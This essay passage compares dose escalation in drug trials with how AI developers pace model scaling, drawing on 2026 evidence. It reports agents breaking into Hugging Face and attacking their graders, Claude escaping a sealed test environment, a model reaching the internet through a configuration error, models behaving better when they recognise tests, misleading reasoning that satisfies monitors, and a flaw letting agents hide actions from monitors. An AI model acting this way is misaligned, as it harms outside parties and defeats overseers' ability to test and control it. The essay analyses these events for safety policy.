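Anthropic's figures reflect the same reasoning as the rule that a dose step should be no larger than the gap between warning and harm. Suppose its tests give a warning at 100 and danger starts at 600. A model just below 100 at one test could reach at most 400 by the next, still a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could continue while the tests ran. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the interval between tests and the minimum gap between warning and danger are both sixfold, so in the worst case a model would reach the danger level just as the next test was due.

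In a drug trial, the gap between the first warning signs and serious danger is a property of the drug, and investigators discover it only by treating patients. AI developers planned to create the gap themselves by making their tests easy enough that a model would pass them well before it became dangerous. That requires a reliable forecast of how a capability grows with compute, which developers did not have. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in 2024 because, it wrote, the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

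It kept the 4x interval at that point but extended the other from three months to six. Anthropic then rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The rewrite seems to have removed the compute rule, because the company's list of later changes doesn't mention the rule and version 3.4 doesn't contain it. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

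If reports are due by calendar rather than by compute multiple, the steps between them grow when progress speeds up. Anthropic's illustration of progress doubling in speed starts from a baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that pace it grows 1.7-fold in three months and threefold in six, so a regular report would come sooner than a 4x rule required. If progress doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, or threefold in three months and ninefold in six. The steps between reports would then be largest when a developer had most reason for caution. The extra analyses reduce this problem, but they depend on Anthropic's judgement of what counts as "significantly" more capable.

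Google revised its framework in February 2025 but still tests how close models are to its danger levels, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The November account of its three stages describes what the company does in the meantime.

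### Whether anyone takes smaller steps after a warning

Neither the early policies nor Anthropic's version 3.4 has a rule like the second half of an accelerated trial, in which a warning leads to smaller increases. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a developer that got a warning had to either activate stronger safeguards or pause until they were ready. Google planned to do the same, or to add more precise tests. Experts at the time also focused mainly on stopping. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

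In 2023, Anthropic raised the idea of smaller steps, writing that models at higher danger levels might need testing after every doubling of effective compute instead of every fourfold increase. It did not commit to this, and the next version of its policy did not make testing more frequent.

The closest real case came in August 2026. OpenAI had just had a serious security incident and had early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might reach the company's critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run while it did smaller-scale training and tested how the models behaved. This is much like a trial investigator returning to a lower dose and adding patients there. However, OpenAI had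 not said beforehand which warning would make it slow down, by how much, or what evidence would let it speed up again.

Competition is one reason developers avoid firm rules of this kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next danger level. The company dropped that unconditional promise in 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 *Updating our Preparedness Framework* similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Investigators in a drug trial don't have this problem, because a rival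 company's faster trial doesn't put their own patients at risk.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a developer's current model is at level 1 on a scale such as effective compute. Warning signs first show up in tests at 100, and serious harm begins at 1,000. The developer raises the level fourfold at each step and tests at 4, 16 and 64 without finding anything. At 256 the tests show warning signs, so the developer switches to 1.5-fold steps and goes on to 384, 576 and 864. This takes seven steps in total. Using 1.5-fold steps from the start would take 17 to reach the same region.

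| Warning begins at | Steps before the switch | First level with a warning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4x | 256 | Reaches 864 after 7 steps |
| 100 | 1.5x | 130 | Reaches 985 after 17 steps |
| 500 | 4x | None before harm | Goes from 256 to 1,024 |
| 500 | 2x | 512 | Reaches 768 after 10 steps |

In the third row, harm starts at only twice the level where the warning appears. A fourfold step has a one in two chance of skipping such a warning, depending on the starting level, while doubling never skips it.

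Waiting for a second warning, as Simon's designs do, would also fail. Even with a warning at 100, a developer who dismissed the result at 256 as a false alarm and took another fourfold step would reach 1,024.

Small steps do not stop the escalation by themselves. After 864, another 1.5-fold step leads to 1,296, well into the harmful range. Drug investigators find the limit by slightly exceeding it. An AI developer can't accept that for large-scale harm, and needs a second, stronger warning sign that appears before the harm does. If a test for that sign turned positive at 700, the developer would see it at 864 and stop. Fourfold steps after the first warning would have gone from 256 straight to 1,024, with no test in between.

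The example assumes that both levels are fixed and the tests are perfect. Real developers know neither level at the start. They also can't be sure that both levels lie on the same scale, since a warning might depend on training compute and the harm on tool access.

### What large early steps would save

Testing takes time and skilled people, and both are limited. Suppose the developer in the example has 34 weeks for testing. Taking 17 small steps would allow two weeks per level. With seven steps, the developer could spend one week on each of the first four and ten weeks on each of the last three, which are the dangerous ones.

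Anthropic's experience supports this. It extended the three-month interval in 2024 because it found that such frequent testing made its teams rush evaluations instead of making them thorough and improving the methods. The 2023 policy also suggested starting with tests that take little effort, such as a simple multiple-choice exam, and running more thorough ones only if the model did well. Accelerated titration similarly starts with one patient per dose and adds more after a warning.

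Safeguards are expensive too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. For certain kinds of training and testing, it requires this monitoring only for models above a given level of capability. The same precautions would cost as much for a model that is clearly too weak to do damage, and they would prevent almost no harm.

Cancer trials also raise doses quickly because low doses probably waste a patient's chance of benefit. This reason hardly applies to AI, since a weak model can still be useful to the people who use it. Slow scaling delays the benefits of better models, but it doesn't leave any identifiable person with a treatment too weak to work. Developers also already have strong commercial reasons to take large steps, so they would gain little from being told to. They could usefully copy the drug trials' advance commitment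 to slow down.

### Consent

A patient who joins a phase 1 trial has agreed to the risk, and an overdose harms only that patient. Most of the people an AI model might harm have not agreed to the risk. Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even a test inside a company can affect outsiders, as happened when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

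One reply is that public bodies can decide for people who can't each be asked, much as the FDA reviews a trial before it starts. The partnership of governments described above would give states a say in each new step. Anthropic now recommends that third parties decide whether a developer's case for safety is good enough, though no third party has that authority over Anthropic today. Outside review would make the decision more legitimate, but it wouldn't reduce the harm if the decision were wrong.

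The lack of consent matters most because it lowers the acceptable risk at each step, which means the steps must be smaller. Suppose, in Simon's model, that the gap between warning and harm is tenfold, the combined variation $s$ is 0.5, and the present level gives a warning 30% of the time. The step can then be as large as 5.7-fold if a 5% risk of serious harm at the next level is acceptable, but at most 2.8-fold if the limit is 0.1%. Nobody has estimated $s$ for AI models, so these figures only illustrate that a developer would need smaller steps than an oncologist facing the same gap, not how much smaller.

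### Models that a developer can't take back

Doctors can usually stop a drug, but whether a developer can stop a model depends on how it was released. If people use the model through the company's own servers, the company can restrict it or switch it off. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives this ability to change access later as a key reason for releasing models in stages. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, as can a thief who steals unpublished weights. Publishing weights is therefore more like giving the gene-editing treatment ART001, which can't be withdrawn once given, than like prescribing a course of tablets.

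Switching a model off also doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI took this into account in 2025, when it made "irremediable" harm one of its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Developers are also reluctant to withdraw a product that customers depend on. In 2023 Anthropic expected that its safety buffer would make withdrawing a model rare, but it has since given up that buffer.

A developer can meet much of this objection by separating training from release. During training and internal testing, the developer has the only copy of the model and can stop work on it or delete it. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI has built a system that stops research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. A developer could then take large early steps in training but widen access in small steps, first to a few employees,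 then to a few trusted customers, then to the public, and publish the weights last, if at all. This reply is weaker for models that might break out of a test environment or be stolen from it, because even the training step may then be impossible to reverse.

### Whether the fast phase is already over

An accelerated trial depends on starting well below the toxic range, and leading AI developers may no longer have such a margin. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release. By August 2026, it could not say that Astra's limitations gave it this confidence about cyberattacks. An investigator who got a comparable result in a drug trial would have left the accelerated phase, and Simon's designs do not allow a return to it.

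A model can be close to danger in one respect and far from it in others, so a developer could widen access faster for some uses than for others. For example, it could quickly expand a model's use in translation while keeping the model away from tools that would help in a cyberattack. This approach is harder to apply to training compute, because a larger training run tends to improve many abilities at once. The most dangerous ability therefore has to determine how quickly compute increases, just as liver damage ends the doubling of a drug's dose even if the patient's kidneys are fine.

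Large steps make more sense for developers well behind the leaders. Like investigators whose drug belongs to a familiar chemical class, they are moving through a range that others have already tested. They could take fourfold steps until they approach the level where a leading model first showed a warning sign. But two models with the same effective compute can differ in what they learned and how they behave, and the trailing developer may have weaker safeguards. It would therefore be sensible to switch to small steps some way below that level. To do this, the developer would need the leader's test results, which the leader has little reason to share in full with a competitor.

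## Whether AI gives a warning before serious harm

Accelerated titration protects patients only if a moderate warning appears at least one step before serious harm. For an AI developer, the warning could be a test result or a minor incident, and each step is a new model. The best evidence on whether such warnings appear in AI concerns cyberattacks, because in 2026 researchers repeatedly tested AI models' ability to carry them out, and models also broke into real systems.

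### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on a simulated attack against a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, got halfway on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a later version of Mythos Preview and for a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems.

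| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Attempts that completed all 32 | Attempts that completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

On the first simulation, the warning came in time, because Opus 4.6 completed half of the attack on average before any model could complete all of it. There was less warning on Cooling Tower, which the first version of Mythos Preview never completed and the next version completed in three of ten attempts. Both are versions of the same model, so a developer that tests only before each release could miss a jump of this size.

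A model would probably complete the simulation before it could do the most serious damage, so completing it would serve as a warning, though nobody knows how much earlier that would be. The simulated network has no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

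### Six months from "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's ratings of its own models also rose through the levels in order. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the top level, "Critical", for its upcoming model Astra. It confirmed that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests led by human experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

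The first warning therefore came about six months before the second. But it still came late, because OpenAI had dropped its medium level the year before. The company still had to delay parts of Astra's development for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, which suggests that they weren't ready in time.

The last stage also went quickly. OpenAI based its August announcement on tests from the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. A company that tested less often would have found out later, when its staff were already using a more capable model.

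### Why a step in compute is not a fixed step in ability

A drug investigator who doubles the dose knows how much more drug the patient gets, but not what it will do. An AI developer who doubles training compute has the same problem, and researchers have argued for years about how serious it is. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in response that many of these jumps came from the scoring, because steady improvement can look sudden when a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer.

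The 32-step attack can illustrate their point. Suppose a model has the same probability $p$ of success at every step and an attempt ends at the first failure. The model then completes the attack with probability $p^{32}$ and completes $p(1-p^{32})/(1-p)$ steps on average.

| Success rate at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
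| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |

Between 90% and 98%, the chance of a complete attack rises from almost nothing to about a half. A tester who recorded only completed attacks would probably see none in ten attempts at 90%, and several at 98%. The average number of steps gives an earlier sign because it is already at nine when complete attacks are still rare. (Real steps differ in difficulty, so AISI's results only roughly follow this pattern.)

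The danger remains despite the argument about scoring. An attacker needs the whole attack to work, so the measure that shows a sudden jump is often the one that matters for harm. A measure that shows gradual progress helps only if testers have chosen it in advance, which requires knowing which ability to look for.

OpenAI's chief scientist doubts that they always will. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers track progress by how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

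$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i.$$

A lower value means better prediction. The table's values come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The probabilities follow from them if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI found at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
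| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Not yet known |

Prediction improves gradually, but its effects can appear suddenly. OpenAI had given its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, the model began answering long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki stresses that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

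A patient in a drug trial who has an unexpected side effect usually notices it and tells a doctor, whereas an AI developer may discover an unexpected ability only when somebody happens to try it.

According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki concedes that log-perplexity also leaves out the gains from reasoning step by step before answering, which greatly increases models' abilities. He expects equal improvements in log-perplexity to matter more as it approaches its unknown minimum. Log-perplexity may still be a better "dose" than compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment from someone at METR that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

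Extending past trends has worked poorly too. AISI measures a model's cyber ability by the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. At the first rate, task length would grow 1.7-fold in half a year, and at the second, 2.4-fold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

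The largest jump of 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% in March and 62.7% in September. A developer that tested every six months would have seen scores rise from near zero to well over half between two consecutive tests. Claude Opus 5 gave a sign of the rise when it scored 30% in July, but a different company had made that model, so OpenAI could learn from the score only because the foundation published it. The jump is evidence of how fast an ability can change, but the puzzles aren't dangerous, so it isn't evidence of how soon harm follows.

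### Tests that give the wrong reading

Test results can miss a warning that exists, and one reason is that the tests have become too easy for the models. AISI's set of short cyber tasks contains only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI can no longer use the set to tell whether the next model is slightly better or many times better, so it is building harder simulations with active defenders.

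Results also depend on how much computing the tester allows. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in this set so that it can compare them over time, and it says this understates their abilities. It allows 100 million tokens in the simulated network attack, and models were still improving at that limit. An attacker with a larger computing budget than the tester could therefore have a dangerous tool before the test gave a warning.

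Cheating makes the measurement even less certain. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. That is a 25-fold difference, or 4.6 doublings. AISI calculates from METR's data that task length doubles every 4.2 months, so changing the scoring rule can shift the estimate by as much as about a year and a half of progress would. A switch rule based on this measure would be useless unless the developer had fixed the scoring beforehand.

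The hardest problem arises when a model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes recognise tests and behave better when they do. If a model takes a forbidden action in 1% of tasks, 100 tests have a 63% chance of catching it at least once. If the model recognises nine in ten of those tests and behaves well in them, the chance falls to 10%. In a drug trial, most patients have no reason to hide a side effect, and a blood test's result doesn't depend on their cooperation.

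Pachocki expects models to recognise tests more often and current methods of checking their behaviour to get worse. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some of them described a similar problem, in which the most advanced internal models give misleading explanations of their reasoning that satisfy human monitors. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how common this is.

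### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026, during a test of cyber skills, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools.) *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents as a swarm that attacked unrelated targets and also tried to hack into the software that graded their work. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he adds that his own company had similar, less severe incidents. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that in one case, Claude got out of a test environment that should have been sealed and into the systems of three real companies.

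A test is supposed to find danger before anyone outside is exposed to it, but in this case the test itself was the exposure, as the first dose of TGN1412 was for the six men who received it. A developer that tests more often after a warning, as it would under accelerated titration, also creates more chances for such an accident unless it first makes the test environment safer.

The incident can also count as the moderate warning itself, since nobody was physically harmed and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, behaving just as badly, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At a doubling every 4.2 months, task length would grow between 2.7-fold and sevenfold in that time. If this were the gap between warning and harm, a step that doubled task length would not skip the gap,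 but a fourfold step might. The estimate is very rough, since it is based on one executive's worry and the dangerous ability may not grow at the same rate as task length.

A test that harmed no one would have been a better source of warning. OpenAI built one in response to the incident, giving models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests. A test like this before July would have given a clear warning.

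Astra made no such attempt, which is encouraging but limited evidence. If OpenAI had run 100 tests, zero attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of 3.6%. At that rate, about 36 agents in a swarm of a thousand would try. Astra may also have recognised the situation as a test. Later that September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

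A switch rule depends on somebody seeing the event that triggers it. OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity since the July incident and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. If some of those actions came before July, they were moderate warnings that nobody noticed at the time. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not checked the fixes.

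### Pauses and restarts in 2026

Developers did respond to the warnings of 2026, mostly by stopping work for a time.

| Month | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August |
| August | OpenAI could not rule out the critical level for Astra | It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
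| September | An OpenAI research model reached the internet | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days |
| September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks | OpenAI shelved the release planned for October |
| November | No particular incident | Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks |

Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company was also moving resources to safety. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

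None of these responses quite matches what happens after the switch in an accelerated trial. A pause gives a developer time to improve its safeguards, but the next model can still be as large a step as it would have been without the pause.

During the September pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of agents try to escape from their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these, tightened security, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. These measures reduce exposure, which is sensible if the main danger is that a model gets out, but they leave the model's abilities unchanged.

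OpenAI took a different approach with Astra, restricting the model's use rather than withholding it when it reached the critical level, the highest rating on the company's scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, two days after the company declared that level and less than four weeks after it first raised the possibility. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The ordinary version refused more harmful requests, and automatic monitors could stop suspicious actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework permits release at this level if safeguards reduce the risk enough, but OpenAI itself judged whether they did.

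Anthropic's delay, by contrast, didn't follow a specific incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to make the model behave as intended more reliably. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, training is now due to start in January, or later if safety work has not progressed enough.

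Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the state of the art and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait resembles the observation period in a drug trial, but is shorter than the 21 or 28 days investigators often use. It would catch a problem that appears in the first days of testing, but not one like the rise in skill between the two versions of Mythos Preview, which came from further development of the same model.

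The value of a short delay also depends on the speed of progress. With task length doubling every 4.2 months, the length of task that models can complete grows about 26% in six weeks, so a six-week delay postpones a fairly small part of one doubling. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If this speed-up continues, each week of delay gives more time to catch up with a given amount of progress, but the interval between a warning and the next model also shrinks.

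### Whether developers should slow down now

Amodei argued in September that developers should improve their models more slowly, because models had increasingly helped to build their successors since the summer, and this could make progress too fast for people to control. His other reason was the Hugging Face incident, which had shown him what badly behaved agents could do together.

An Anthropic co-founder's reason for not supporting a slowdown in 2023 is close to the reasoning behind accelerated titration, in which investigators spend little time at doses too low to produce informative side effects. Models at that time could not act coherently on their own, so he thought developers would have learned little about dangerous behaviour by studying them for longer. By 2026 the models could do enough, and went wrong often enough, to make the extra time useful. The Indian Express' *Anthropic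 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he wants developers to do with the time: run their operations more carefully, study what happens inside models, test them better and align them with human values.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes that developers can build it safely. He instead proposes laws that would require safety assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside each company and limits on how fast models can improve their successors. The laws would also block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. This last requirement would be a switch rule if the law fixed the levels and the required evidence in advance.

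Several competitors supported at least the aim, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Musk said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a release would not have prevented the 2026 break-ins, which happened during internal tests. Replying to Mills's report, an Anthropic spokesperson similarly said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

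Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can stop when it finds a problem, and there is no reason to hold back the others. Events in 2026 partly support him, since OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work though no law required it. But his view depends on companies finding problems before they do harm, and OpenAI's July incident is a counterexample.

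Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, relies more on the courts. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports his view that developers would face enormous civil and criminal liability if their models did damage. He said that labs should shut down if their models prove unsafe, but called the current fears a distraction and not a reason for regulation. Liability gives companies a strong reason to avoid harm that they can foresee and pay for. It works less well when the damage would exceed the company's value or when the company hasn't recognised that its model is dangerous. Huang has a commercial interest in fast growth because Nvidia sells the chips that developers use, just as Anthropic may benefit from rules that it already follows.

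International competition is a stronger objection to acting alone. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart from each other and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead over China if nobody else slowed down. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI had argued in June that no single company should decide the pace.

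Other critics think Anthropic has done too little. Tech Trenches' newsletter article *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the six-week delay, because nobody outside the company had seen the original date. It also notes that new products continued to appear on schedule. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October stock market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The evaluators who now work inside the company might be able to confirm future delays. Mowshowitz's more basic objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that even the best current safety practice is far from adequate. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly want to stop training new models altogether.

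These positions differ partly over how much warning to expect. Zuckerberg's approach of stopping when a problem appears could be enough if serious harm is several steps away and tests will show it coming. But if the next model might have a dangerous ability that nobody is testing for, a developer that waits for a warning may stop too late.

Pachocki's proposal is meant for the second case. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on log-perplexity and other measures, and not to cross them until their monitoring of models has improved in specified ways. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A fixed limit, like the 800-microgram rule in the CC-3 trial, slows development even when no test has found anything wrong,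 but someone still has to set it below the harmful range. For a model at 0.68, OpenAI can go by earlier models, but those did not show in advance which abilities would come next.
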